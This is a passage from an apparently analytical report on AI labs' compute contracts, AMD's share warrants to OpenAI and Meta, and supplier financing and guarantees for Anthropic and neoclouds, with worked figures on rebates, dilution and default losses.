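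The $417 billion in the table is the hardest figure to interpret. UA.News, relaying Fortune, dates it to 31 December 2025. But Anthropic only began signing with SpaceX in May 2026, and its Google and Amazon minimums start in April and May of that year. Either the date is wrong or the figure leaves out several of the largest contracts.

Even Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion isn't all firm. About $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, which leaves $681.6 billion, or 76%. The total also excludes the Google chips reserved for 2028 to 2031, which would bring it to between $1.02 trillion and $1.05 trillion. The $681.6 billion figure is the better measure of what Anthropic must pay, while the larger total is closer to the future supply it has a claim on. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration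 Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and both figures will soon be out of date.

A firm contract is also only worth as much as the buyer can pay. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, and as of June customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic looks able to pay the $69.8 billion due over the next year, since it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised most of another $81.3 billion in its November share sale. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. But $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and Anthropic can't pay that unless its revenue keeps growing. If it couldn't pay, its suppliers would probably renegotiate, since taking back a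 data centre full of chips wouldn't help them much if nobody else wanted to rent it at the same price.

### OpenAI's $730 billion

OpenAI has about $730 billion of commitments to five suppliers. The companies have announced most of the amounts but have not disclosed most of the cancellation terms.

| Supplier | Amount | How the parties described it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | $300bn | five years |
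| Microsoft | $250bn | additional cloud purchases |
| Amazon | $138bn | $38bn in November 2025, $100bn more in early 2026 |
| CoreWeave | up to $22.4bn | three successive agreements |
| Cerebras | over $20bn | inference on Cerebras's own chips |
| Total | about $730bn | |

This total combines at least one figure that is a maximum with at least one that is a minimum. CoreWeave's terms are the easiest to guess because it has told its shareholders that it mostly sells under take-or-pay contracts. For the three largest items, which make up 94% of the total, outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI would owe if it wanted to stop in 2028.

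The suppliers' accounts offer a rough check on which commitments are binding. US accounting rules allow a company to report future revenue from a contract only to the extent that it can enforce the contract. If the customer can leave on 90 days' notice without a substantial penalty, only revenue up to the earliest possible exit counts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together made up roughly half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. OpenAI's three largest contracts come to $688 billion. Anthropic's deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft add $250 billion at the September minimums, or $330 billion at the press figures. Either way, the total is close to half the backlog, which suggests that the suppliers regard most of OpenAI's $688 billion as enforceable. "Roughly half" is too imprecise to check any single contract.

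OpenAI's own figures have varied more than Anthropic's. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The figures cover different periods, and the larger one also appears to have included plans with chip makers that weren't yet contracts. The 10-gigawatt chip plan that OpenAI announced with Broadcom in October 2025 was based on a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the parties write the contract. According to The Information, Broadcom later refused to finance production of the chips unless Microsoft, which hadn't been part of the announcement, agreed to buy roughly 40% of them.

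### Nvidia's letter of intent

In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. News reports, including one in Observer a month later, listed the arrangement as a deal alongside Oracle's $300 billion contract. The Nvidia arrangement fails the first two questions, since it was a letter of intent and the $100 billion was a ceiling. In its quarterly report that November, Nvidia warned shareholders that it might never sign a definitive agreement.

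Nvidia didn't sign a contract on the terms of its 2025 letter with OpenAI, which described an investment of up to $100 billion. In early 2026 it instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares as part of a larger funding round. This purchase replaced the earlier plan, so the two amounts shouldn't be added together, and the other $70 billion never became an obligation. Under the letter, Nvidia would have invested in stages as each gigawatt of its chips was installed, and this link worried people who study competition. The share purchase gives Nvidia a stake in a large customer without that schedule. An analysis of Nvidia's market power that still relies on the 2025 announcement therefore overstates Nvidia's commitment and misdescribes its terms.

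### Counting the same gigawatt twice

A single data centre can appear in a chip order, a building lease, a cloud contract and a loan. Adding up the capacity in these agreements counts the same megawatts more than once, but adding up the dollars is sometimes correct. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic signs separate contracts for the building and the hardware inside it, so the two payments can be added. In an ordinary cloud contract, the rent already covers the chips, so adding the cloud company's chip order counts those dollars twice.

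Loans also cause double counting. On 26 October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, so a total for the AI industry should include the $63 billion or the rent, not both.

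TensorWave, a neocloud that runs on AMD's accelerators, has 457 megawatts, which may overlap with the 6 gigawatts OpenAI has agreed on with AMD. If OpenAI uses TensorWave's capacity and AMD counts chips that reach OpenAI through a cloud company, the 457 megawatts are part of the 6 gigawatts and the total stays at 6. If another customer uses the capacity, or AMD counts only direct purchases, the total is 6.457 gigawatts. These details also affect OpenAI's warrants for AMD shares, which depend on how many gigawatts OpenAI buys. Until the end user and AMD's counting rule are both clear, 6 gigawatts is the safer total.

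### Contracts that have ended

A buyer that changes its mind has to cancel a lease but can let a letter of intent expire. In February 2025 analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data-centre leases for a couple of hundred megawatts and let letters of intent for more than a gigawatt expire. Microsoft is also winding down a rental of Oracle's compute that dates from 2023. The capacity goes back to Oracle, which can rent it to someone else, so the contract kept it from other buyers for about three years.

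Losing a customer is much worse for smaller developers than for Oracle, because they need signed tenants to borrow the money to build. Fermi is building a power and data-centre campus near Amarillo, Texas. In December 2025 a prospective tenant, which Fermi didn't name, ended an agreement to advance up to $150 million towards construction, and a lease with TensorWave later lapsed. A lapsed lease can mean that a site never opens, and anyone who had counted its megawatts as new supply has to subtract them.

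## What a supplier's warrant is worth and what it rewards

AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta each cover six gigawatts of accelerators but commit the buyer to only the first. To encourage each customer to buy the other five, AMD gave it a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. At AMD's share price of about $540 in early November 2026, 160 million shares were worth $86.4 billion, and OpenAI or Meta would pay $1.6 million for them.

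The customer can buy the shares only after they vest, which happens in portions called tranches as it buys more chips and meets other conditions. AMD outlined these terms to the US securities regulator in its *Form 8-K* (2025) for OpenAI and its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) for Meta.

| Term | OpenAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of warrant | 5 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
| Shares and price | up to 160 million at $0.01 | up to 160 million at $0.01 |
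| Binding order | first gigawatt | first gigawatt |
| First tranche vests | on delivery of the first gigawatt | on shipment of the first gigawatt |
| Middle tranches vest | as purchases grow and AMD's share price passes rising targets | as purchases grow and AMD's share price passes rising targets |
| Final tranche vests | at six gigawatts and a $600 share price | at six gigawatts and a $600 share price |
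| Before the customer can exercise | technical and commercial conditions | technical and commercial conditions |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031 |

AMD blacked out the vesting schedule in the published copy of OpenAI's warrant and withheld parts of Meta's. The two notices give only the first and last vesting steps, not the number of tranches, the number of shares in each or the share prices that unlock the middle ones.

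The notices help determine whether the TensorWave megawatts count toward OpenAI's six gigawatts. OpenAI's purchases count even when it makes them indirectly, through third parties that the agreement authorises. TensorWave's chips therefore count if it is one of those parties and OpenAI uses them. Meta's terms are narrower, since a third party has to buy for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates.

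Any of OpenAI's warrant shares that haven't vested by October 2030 lapse, or sooner if AMD ends the supply agreement for cause. AMD started shipping the MI450, the chip the first gigawatt depends on, in September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *AMD Soars After Blowout $17 Billion Guide* (2026). That leaves OpenAI about four years to buy all six gigawatts.

### Whether Meta's warrant has a share-price condition

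AMD's warrants to OpenAI and Meta both include share-price thresholds. A Reuters story from November 2026, republished by Business Standard, claimed that only OpenAI's does, but AMD's February notice makes vesting of Meta's warrant depend on AMD share-price thresholds that "escalate to $600 per share for the final tranche". Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, a Swedish report on the same quarterly results, cited that notice for the $600 figure, and AMD also mentioned the thresholds when it announced the deal. The only difference on this point is that the notice for OpenAI's warrant adds unexplained "stock performance thresholds" to the price targets. That may be where Reuters went wrong.

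The condition looked demanding when Meta signed, because AMD's shares closed that day at $196.60, according to Fintool, and would have to triple to meet it. Freedom Bunker gives a closing price of $483.90 on 3 November, after a month in which the shares lost more than a quarter of their value. This suggests that they were at or near $600 in early October. Whether that met the condition depends on how the unpublished schedule measures the price, since a single day's close is much easier to reach than, say, an average over several weeks.

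### The warrant as a volume rebate

A volume rebate is money back for buying more. AMD's warrants do the same thing with shares, and the parties more or less describe them that way. The text of OpenAI's warrant calls it "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases", and both companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax. The customer's real price is then:

Effective price per unit = (list price × units − vested shares × share price) ÷ units

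Reuters reported that Meta would buy up to $60 billion of chips from AMD over five years, which comes to a list price of $10 billion for each of the six gigawatts, before subtracting the value of the warrant. At the share price on signing, all 160 million shares would be worth 160 million × $196.60 ≈ $31.5 billion. The effective price would then be ($60 billion − $31.5 billion) ÷ 6 ≈ $4.8 billion per gigawatt, less than half the list price. If the stock reached $540, the shares would be worth $86.4 billion, more than Meta's purchases, and the effective price would be ($60 billion − $86.4 billion) ÷ 6 = −$4.4 billion per gigawatt.

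Part of the explanation is that $60 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt, is probably too low. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke of "double-digit billions" per gigawatt and declined to give a total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). On AMD's call about the deal (AMD, 2026), its finance chief, Jean Hu, said "significant double digit billions". Ten billion is the smallest amount that fits Su's description, and it hardly fits Hu's. Fortune (2026) put the deal at up to $100 billion, or $16.7 billion per gigawatt.

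| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Effective price per gigawatt if Meta spends $60bn | Effective price per gigawatt if Meta spends $100bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $196.60 (at signing) | $31.5bn | $4.8bn | $11.4bn |
| $540 (early November 2026) | $86.4bn | −$4.4bn | $2.3bn |
| $600 (last threshold) | $96.0bn | −$6.0bn | $0.7bn |

Even at $100 billion, the rebate would be 31% at AMD's share price on the day of signing and 86% at $540 a share. Those are upper limits because the calculation treats every share as already vested. Some shares might never vest, so Meta's warrant was worth less than $31.5 billion when it signed. How much less depends on the odds that Meta buys all six gigawatts and that AMD's shares reach $600, and nobody outside the two companies can estimate the odds of the full purchase well.

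The $600 threshold also means that Meta can't receive the whole warrant unless AMD's shares have at some point tripled from the signing price. The deal could therefore cost more than $31.5 billion. If Meta completes its purchases and the last tranche vests as AMD's shares reach $600, the whole warrant will be worth $96 billion, three times as much.

The rebate also arrives in lumps, which affects whether Meta or OpenAI buys a little more. Suppose, for illustration, that the warrant vested in six equal tranches of about 26.7 million shares, one per gigawatt. A customer that had bought 5.9 gigawatts would need another 0.1, costing $1 billion to $1.7 billion at the list prices above, to collect a last tranche worth $16 billion at $600 a share. Until it reached the threshold, it would get nothing extra for buying one more rack. The real steps are secret, but any schedule with thresholds gives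 a customer just short of one a strong reason to buy AMD's chips, even if it would otherwise prefer Nvidia's.

### Why the rebate grows as AMD's shares rise

AMD promised a number of shares rather than a dollar amount, so each extra dollar on the share price adds $160 million to the value of a fully vested warrant. The contract price of the chips presumably stays the same. At $375 a share, the 160 million shares would equal the value of a $60 billion chip purchase, and at $625 they would equal a $100 billion purchase. A higher share price also meets more of the vesting thresholds, so "vested shares" and "share price" in the formula can rise together. If AMD's shares had stayed at $196.60, the final tranche would not have vested even if Meta had bought six gigawatts.

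The discount costs AMD more when the company is doing well, whereas a cash rebate would cost the same either way. AMD also couldn't have afforded to pay in cash. Meta's warrant alone was worth up to $31.5 billion at signing, while AMD held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its free cash flow in the next quarter was only $554 million on revenue of $13.4 billion. Paying in shares let a challenger to Nvidia offer a discount it couldn't fund in cash, which is the best argument that such warrants help competition.

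Filings Digest (2026), a newsletter on company reports, adds two accounting advantages for AMD. The cost comes later, as the customer reaches its milestones, and AMD avoids a direct price cut that would have lowered its gross margin. There may also be a commercial advantage, since every other customer could have asked for the same price cut if Meta had received one.

The customer takes on some risk in return. Its discount depends on how well AMD does, which depends partly on AMD's other customers, so OpenAI's warrant gains value when Meta buys AMD chips. AMD says the warrants align the companies' strategic interests, which is true while a customer is waiting for its shares to vest but need not be true afterwards. OpenAI has no vote at AMD until it exercises its warrant. It can then sell the shares on the open market, though there are some limits on private sales to buyers on a confidential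 list. OpenAI could use the money to pay for more chips from AMD or any other supplier.

The parties evidently expected the stake to become large. US law strictly regulates investment companies, which broadly are businesses that mainly hold securities. If OpenAI's lawyers can't rule out that it has become one, the warrant lets the company pass some of the warrant or the shares to outside investors or its own shareholders.

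It isn't clear how many orders the rebate won. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, told Reuters that incentives played a role in some sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was the bigger factor. His view gets some support from the companies that AMD says are already running work on its new racks, which include Microsoft and Oracle. Reports on AMD's warrants mention none for either company. Anthropic is also on the list, though AMD agreed to invest in Anthropic as part of their deal. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Meta would have ordered as much without the shares, and AMD presumably thought they wouldn't.

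### What AMD's shareholders give up

When a customer exercises a warrant, AMD issues new shares, and each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. AMD (2026) had 1,630,410,843 shares at the end of January, and Realtid's November figure is about 1.64 billion. The two warrants could add 320 million:

- measured against existing shares, 320 million ÷ 1.64 billion ≈ 19.5%
- measured against all shares after the issue, 320 million ÷ 1.96 billion ≈ 16.3%

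The reported "10%" of AMD that each customer could get is 160 million shares divided by AMD's existing shares. If both customers exercised their warrants in full, each would own about 8.2% of the company, and an existing 1% stake would shrink to 0.84%. At $540 a share, the new shares would be worth about $173 billion, and AMD would receive $3.2 million for them.

Existing shareholders don't necessarily lose that $173 billion. They break even if the two deals make AMD as a whole worth 19.5% more than it would have been without them, and gain if the deals add more than that. Investors seemed optimistic at first. Before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement, AMD's shares rose from $196.60 to $214.89. That added about $30 billion to the value of its 1.63 billion shares, even after whatever investors had subtracted for the dilution. One morning's trading is weak evidence about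 a five-year contract, but it does show that investors didn't see the warrant as a simple giveaway.

The value of these warrants moves quickly with the share price, so any estimate needs to give its date and the share price used. Scott (2026), writing in the Foreign Policy Journal, put each warrant at roughly $72.6 billion on 24 November, which implies about $454 a share. Three weeks earlier, at $540 a share, each customer's warrant would have been worth almost $14 billion more.

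### The $1.1 billion charge

AMD deducted $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share, from its profit for the quarter that ended on 26 September 2026 to account for the two warrants. This is AMD's own figure, which Realtid took from the company's quarterly report, and it is used here instead of the $1.07 billion given by Reuters or the $1.2 billion in Ámbito's *El acuerdo de AMD con Meta y OpenAI*. The non-cash charge records the expected cost of shares that AMD may have to hand over later, and it appears now because shipments under the two agreements have begun.

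The amount is only about 0.6% of $173 billion. AMD has shipped very little of the 12 gigawatts, and it doesn't recognise the whole cost at once.

Realtid reports that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter. AMD does this because it doesn't yet know what the rebate will cost. A $1 billion cash rebate has a fixed cost, but the cost of the warrants depends on the share price and on the chance that the customers meet their conditions, and both keep changing until the shares are issued. Hu attributed the third-quarter charge mainly to a higher share price and to changes in those chances.

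As a simplified example, suppose a warrant is worth $100 billion and AMD has so far recognised 1% of it, or $1 billion, as a cost. If the share price then rises by 20%, the warrant is worth $120 billion, and 1% of it is $1.2 billion. AMD has to recognise another $200 million, which reduces its reported profit, even if it hasn't shipped another chip. If the share price falls, part of the earlier cost reverses. Hu expects the charge to grow as AMD and its customers move through the agreements. She also said that dilution will start only when OpenAI and Meta meet the conditions for vesting and exercise, and that AMD expects to say more about the timing in 2027.

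The treatment matters to anyone working out what AMD earns on its chips. AMD reported $1.46 a share under standard accounting rules and $2.09 on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out the warrant charge. Its adjusted gross margin, 56% of revenue, is therefore a poor guide to the price OpenAI or Meta effectively pays. That margin could stay the same even if the rebate to these two customers, the largest AMD has announced, doubled. A regulator comparing AMD's prices with Nvidia's would have to subtract the rebate first.

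### Warrants from Cerebras, Marvell and Qualcomm

Reuters lists three chip companies besides AMD that have given warrants to customers. Cerebras, a start-up, gave OpenAI warrants tied to a $20 billion commitment. Marvell gave Google warrants to buy a stake that could be worth $12.2 billion. Qualcomm, best known for its phone chips, gave Amazon warrants as part of a $60 billion deal for AI data-centre chips.

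Reuters gives no vesting terms for these warrants, so their value is hard to judge. The Marvell figure is also ambiguous. If Google pays one cent a share, as OpenAI and Meta do, a warrant for a $12.2 billion stake is worth nearly $12.2 billion. Realtid describes it as a right to buy shares *for* $12.2 billion. If that means Google would pay that sum, the warrant is worth only the amount by which Marvell's shares rise above the agreed price, plus something for the chance of a further rise. The two values could differ by many billions of dollars.

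Competition lawyers would want to know what the customer has to do to earn the shares. A warrant can reward total volume, so a customer gets its shares for buying six gigawatts, however much it buys elsewhere. It could instead reward buying a certain percentage of the customer's chips from the supplier, for example by vesting only if that figure is at least 80% of its accelerators. Under those terms, a customer with an AMD warrant could lose its shares by placing a big order with Nvidia, even if it bought no fewer chips from AMD.

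| Supplier and customer | Reported size of deal | Reported equity | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD and OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | up to 160 million shares at $0.01 | total volume, plus AMD's share price |
| AMD and Meta | 6 gigawatts, up to $60–100bn | up to 160 million shares at $0.01 | total volume, plus AMD's share price |
| Cerebras and OpenAI | $20bn | warrants | probably total volume |
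| Marvell and Google | – | stake of up to $12.2bn | unknown |
| Qualcomm and Amazon | $60bn | warrants | probably total volume |

None of the published terms rewards a customer for buying a particular share of its chips from the supplier. The evidence is fairly strong for AMD, whose notices to the regulator define the purchase milestones in gigawatts of AMD's own chips and don't mention anyone else's. But AMD kept secret the "technical and commercial conditions" that a customer must meet before it can exercise its warrant, and these could in principle include a promise to limit purchases from Nvidia. There is no sign of such a promise, and OpenAI has continued to buy Nvidia's chips, but only a regulator with the unredacted contract could rule it out. The Cerebras and Qualcomm warrants seem to reward total volume, but this is a guess based on Reuters describing them alongside a dollar amount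 of purchases.

A volume target can still act like a share-of-needs requirement if it is close to everything the customer will buy. OpenAI announced more than 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, so AMD's six gigawatts would be less than a fifth, leaving plenty of room for other suppliers. But many of those announcements weren't binding. If OpenAI ends up with only 10 gigawatts by October 2030, when the warrant expires, AMD's six would be 60% of that.

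## Who bears the loss when suppliers finance their customers

AMD's warrants make chips cheaper for a customer that can already raise most of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic often can't, and their suppliers now also help them pay through vendor financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money, credit or guarantees to buy its products. Car and aircraft makers have offered vendor financing for decades, but they spread the risk over many buyers. Robert Leitao, managing partner of the bank Rothschild & Co, called the AI version "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" in Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

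### Shares, loans and guarantees

A supplier that buys a customer's shares pays cash at the start and can lose all of that money, but no more, if the customer fails. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven of its suppliers agreed to buy $26.0 billion of shares at the offer price of $83, according to Cape Fear Advisors. AMD's promised investment in Anthropic is the same kind of support. The suppliers get little control in return. "Strategic business partners" hold most of a class of non-voting Anthropic shares, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake.

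If a customer fails, it has to repay a supplier that lent it money before its shareholders get anything. Many of the loans to Anthropic are convertible notes, which can turn into shares. Amazon bought $8.0 billion of them between 2023 and 2025. Its notes gave it a fixed claim on 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at $83 a share.

Anthropic can borrow up to another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Amazon's credit becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, some of Google's funding could stop when Anthropic needed it.

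A supplier that gives a guarantee promises to pay if the customer doesn't, or if the customer's equipment sells for too little. It pays nothing unless one of these happens, so it can promise far more than it holds in cash. Broadcom has given a guarantee for Anthropic's chips and has also agreed to lend Anthropic part of the rent.

### Paying rent with notes

Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the quarterly fees that a subsidiary owes under an equipment lease, so it receives no cash from them. The notes could cover about a third of Anthropic's five-year, $125.2 billion TPU lease.

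A note normally carries 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash either. Each quarter Broadcom adds it to the debt, so the interest earns interest. If $1 billion of notes stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe:

- at 9%: $1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion
- at 13%: $1 billion × (1 + 0.13 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.90 billion

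If Broadcom takes shares instead, the cost to Anthropic's other shareholders depends on the conversion price. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the financing agreements it published, but lenders to young companies often get a discount on the market price. If the notes converted at 85% of the market price with the shares at $83, Broadcom would pay $70.55 a share, and $42 billion of notes would become about 595 million shares worth $49.4 billion. The extra $7.4 billion would come from the other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink.

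The loan helps least in a crisis. Reuters reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the $42 billion to pay it. Broadcom would apparently keep lending through a minor breach, at 13%, but could stop in a serious one. Broadcom also has some of Anthropic's cash as security, in a restricted account that Anthropic opened in April 2026 and may have to top up.

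Anthropic also warned that Broadcom's roles as both supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute. A lender worried about repayment can usually only refuse more credit, but Broadcom also sets the price of the hardware its borrower needs to earn the money to repay the loan.

### Broadcom's guarantee

Broadcom guarantees part of a $63 billion deal from October 2026, in which a new company buys Broadcom equipment with borrowed money and leases it to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). About $43.5 billion of the money is senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Blackstone is providing junior debt, which the company repays only after the senior debt.

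If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to make up any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and the price the racks sell for, as International Business Times Australia's *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop* explains from Broadcom's filing of 27 October:

Broadcom's payment = 72.5% × outstanding lease amount − sale price of the racks (or zero, if the sale price is higher)

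Suppose Anthropic stops paying when it still owes $40 billion, 72.5% of which is $29 billion. Leaving out legal costs and anything recovered from Anthropic, the loss divides as follows.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Loss left for the other investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $35bn | nothing | $5bn |
| $29bn | nothing | $11bn |
| $20bn | $9bn | $11bn |
| $10bn | $19bn | $11bn |

Blackstone and any other junior investors bear the first $11 billion of the loss. If the sale price is below $29 billion, Broadcom bears the rest of the loss, and the senior lenders lose nothing as long as Broadcom can pay.

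Broadcom puts its maximum liability at about $43 billion. It would lose that much only if Anthropic defaulted with about $59 billion outstanding ($43 billion ÷ 0.725) and the racks were worthless. Broadcom's investor slides, described in TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic*, show the exposure falling in a straight line to zero over five years of payments. The risk therefore depends on whether the chips lose value faster than Anthropic pays.

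After two years on that schedule, Anthropic would owe 60% of the original lease amount, and Broadcom's guarantee would cover 72.5% of that, or 43.5% of the original. Suppose the racks start out worth the original lease amount and lose value in a straight line. If they last seven years, they would be worth 71% of that amount after two years, and a default would cost Broadcom nothing. If they last three years, they would be worth 33%, and Broadcom would owe the difference between that and the 43.5% it guaranteed, which is about $6 billion of the original $59 billion.

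The real loss could easily be larger. Broadcom says a payout has a "low probability", citing Anthropic's expected profits and the lasting value of the racks. Both could fall short at once. If Anthropic defaults, the most likely reason is that customers want less AI than it expected, and used accelerators would then sell badly. TPUs might sell worse than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software that runs on them. Broadcom can also take over the lease, which would help if it could find another tenant.

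Broadcom had already made a similar promise in June 2026. Its quarterly report describes a guarantee of up to $29 billion on the five-year leases of "a customer", without naming Anthropic. The guarantee supports a $35 billion deal led by the investment firm Apollo. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, found that Apollo held both the riskiest part of that financing and some of its senior notes. If the two guarantees are separate, Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $72 billion. It had about $24 billion of cash on 2 August and generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter that ended that day, so the maximum exceeds five quarters of free cash flow at that rate.

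The notes can also add to Broadcom's risk. Each dollar of rent that Anthropic pays reduces the guarantee by 72.5 cents. If Anthropic may pay the rent on these leases with notes, each dollar paid that way would also add a full dollar to what it owes Broadcom. The agreement lets Broadcom name a financing partner, though, which could take over some of the loan.

### Nvidia's and Google's support for neoclouds

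Nvidia and Google have mostly given their guarantees to companies that rent out chips or buildings. In September 2025 CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, told the US securities regulator that until April 2032 Nvidia would buy any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Two months later, Nvidia said in its quarterly report that it had guaranteed up to $860 million on a partner's data-centre lease. The partner had put $470 million in escrow, so Nvidia's likely loss was much smaller.

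Nvidia's promise to pay for CoreWeave's unused capacity protects CoreWeave's lenders against weak demand, but Nvidia would have to pay just as its own chip sales were falling. Nvidia also backs Lambda, according to a note by the credit-research firm Octus on Lambda's contract with Anthropic. Part of the money Nvidia puts into such companies returns to it when they buy its chips. *Broadcom выдаст Anthropic кредит на $42 млрд под закупку чипов* (2026), a Russian report on Broadcom's loan to Anthropic, cites a Financial Times story that Nvidia has also talked to insurers about loans secured on its chips.

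Google guarantees some of the obligations of Fluidstack, the neocloud that builds for Anthropic. In August 2025 Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to its landlord, TeraWulf, and received warrants that raised its potential stake in TeraWulf to about 14%. If Fluidstack fails, Google bears the loss up to that limit, but it gains if TeraWulf's shares rise.

### Whether the money goes in a circle

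Critics call these arrangements circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. At a gross margin of 69%, which Broadcom earned across its whole business in the quarter to 3 May 2026, the chips cost about $3.1 billion to make, so that is in effect what the supplier paid for the shares.

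If the lab fails, the supplier loses $3.1 billion in cash. Its shareholders could lose far more if they assumed the $10 billion of sales would recur every year. The revenue is legal and real in the accounting sense, but it is little evidence of demand for the chips from buyers the supplier doesn't finance.

Suppliers say that other lenders are willing to finance their customers. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the $63 billion deal "validates that there is capital available" to finance growing demand for compute. This is weak evidence, because Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt, about 69% of the total, so the lenders' willingness mostly shows that they trust Broadcom.

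The labs' sales are better evidence of final demand. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that about 9% of it came from Microsoft and SoftBank, both of which had invested in OpenAI. Most of the rest presumably came from people and companies that wanted to use the product. But OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Revenue covered only about 38% of those costs, so investors had to pay for much of the compute.

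Anthropic is closer to funding itself from revenue. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in $68 billion over a year, roughly what it owes suppliers in the next twelve months. That would leave nothing for staff or other costs, and its supplier bill will grow. For both labs, circular financing matters much less if revenue keeps growing fast enough to replace the suppliers' money.

### OpenAI's missed target

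In early December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled. Its annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The German article *OpenAI-Umsatzlücke* puts the internal target for the fourth quarter at about $62 billion. It lists four reported reasons: a poor start for the model GPT-6.2, a billing correction, usage limits that ChatGPT users reached sooner, and stronger competition.

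OpenAI's reply, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, didn't dispute the figure. A spokesperson said annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and advertising was growing fast. That is compatible with the reported stall, which came after the quarter ended in September. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6% of the total, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*, so even fast growth there can't yet fill a $12 billion gap.

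An Axios report of 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), relied on unnamed sources and appears to conflict with the Journal's figure of about $50 billion for the end of that month. OpenAI can't have lost $20 billion of annual revenue in a day or two, so the two reports probably used different measures. Axios's sources may have counted signed contracts that customers weren't yet paying for, or a forecast. *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, describes the $70 billion as a level that OpenAI had promised investors. That would also explain why the fourth-quarter target was lower than the revenue Axios reported. The $50 billion is the safer number for judging whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers.

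It is nearly four times OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025, which is hard to explain as suppliers' money circulating. But OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by 2030, or nearly $190 billion a year if spread evenly over 2027 to 2030. The Journal reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had warned colleagues that the company might not be able to meet future contracts if revenue grew too slowly. OpenAI had also cut the new funding it was seeking from at least $30 billion to $20 billion, at a lower valuation. A lab whose revenue falls short needs more outside money at a time when investors offer less.

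The companies that build for OpenAI would bear much of the loss. Oracle holds about 40% of the commitments and has to build data centres for them before most of the rent arrives. Its shares fell about 8% on 4 December, according to 中财网. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI are worth less than a tenth as much as Oracle's, yet its shares were down 11% by late morning. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* notes that companies like CoreWeave must also finance data centres and equipment, so doubt about future customers hurts them more. Cerebras, which is far smaller than Oracle, would struggle to replace its OpenAI order.

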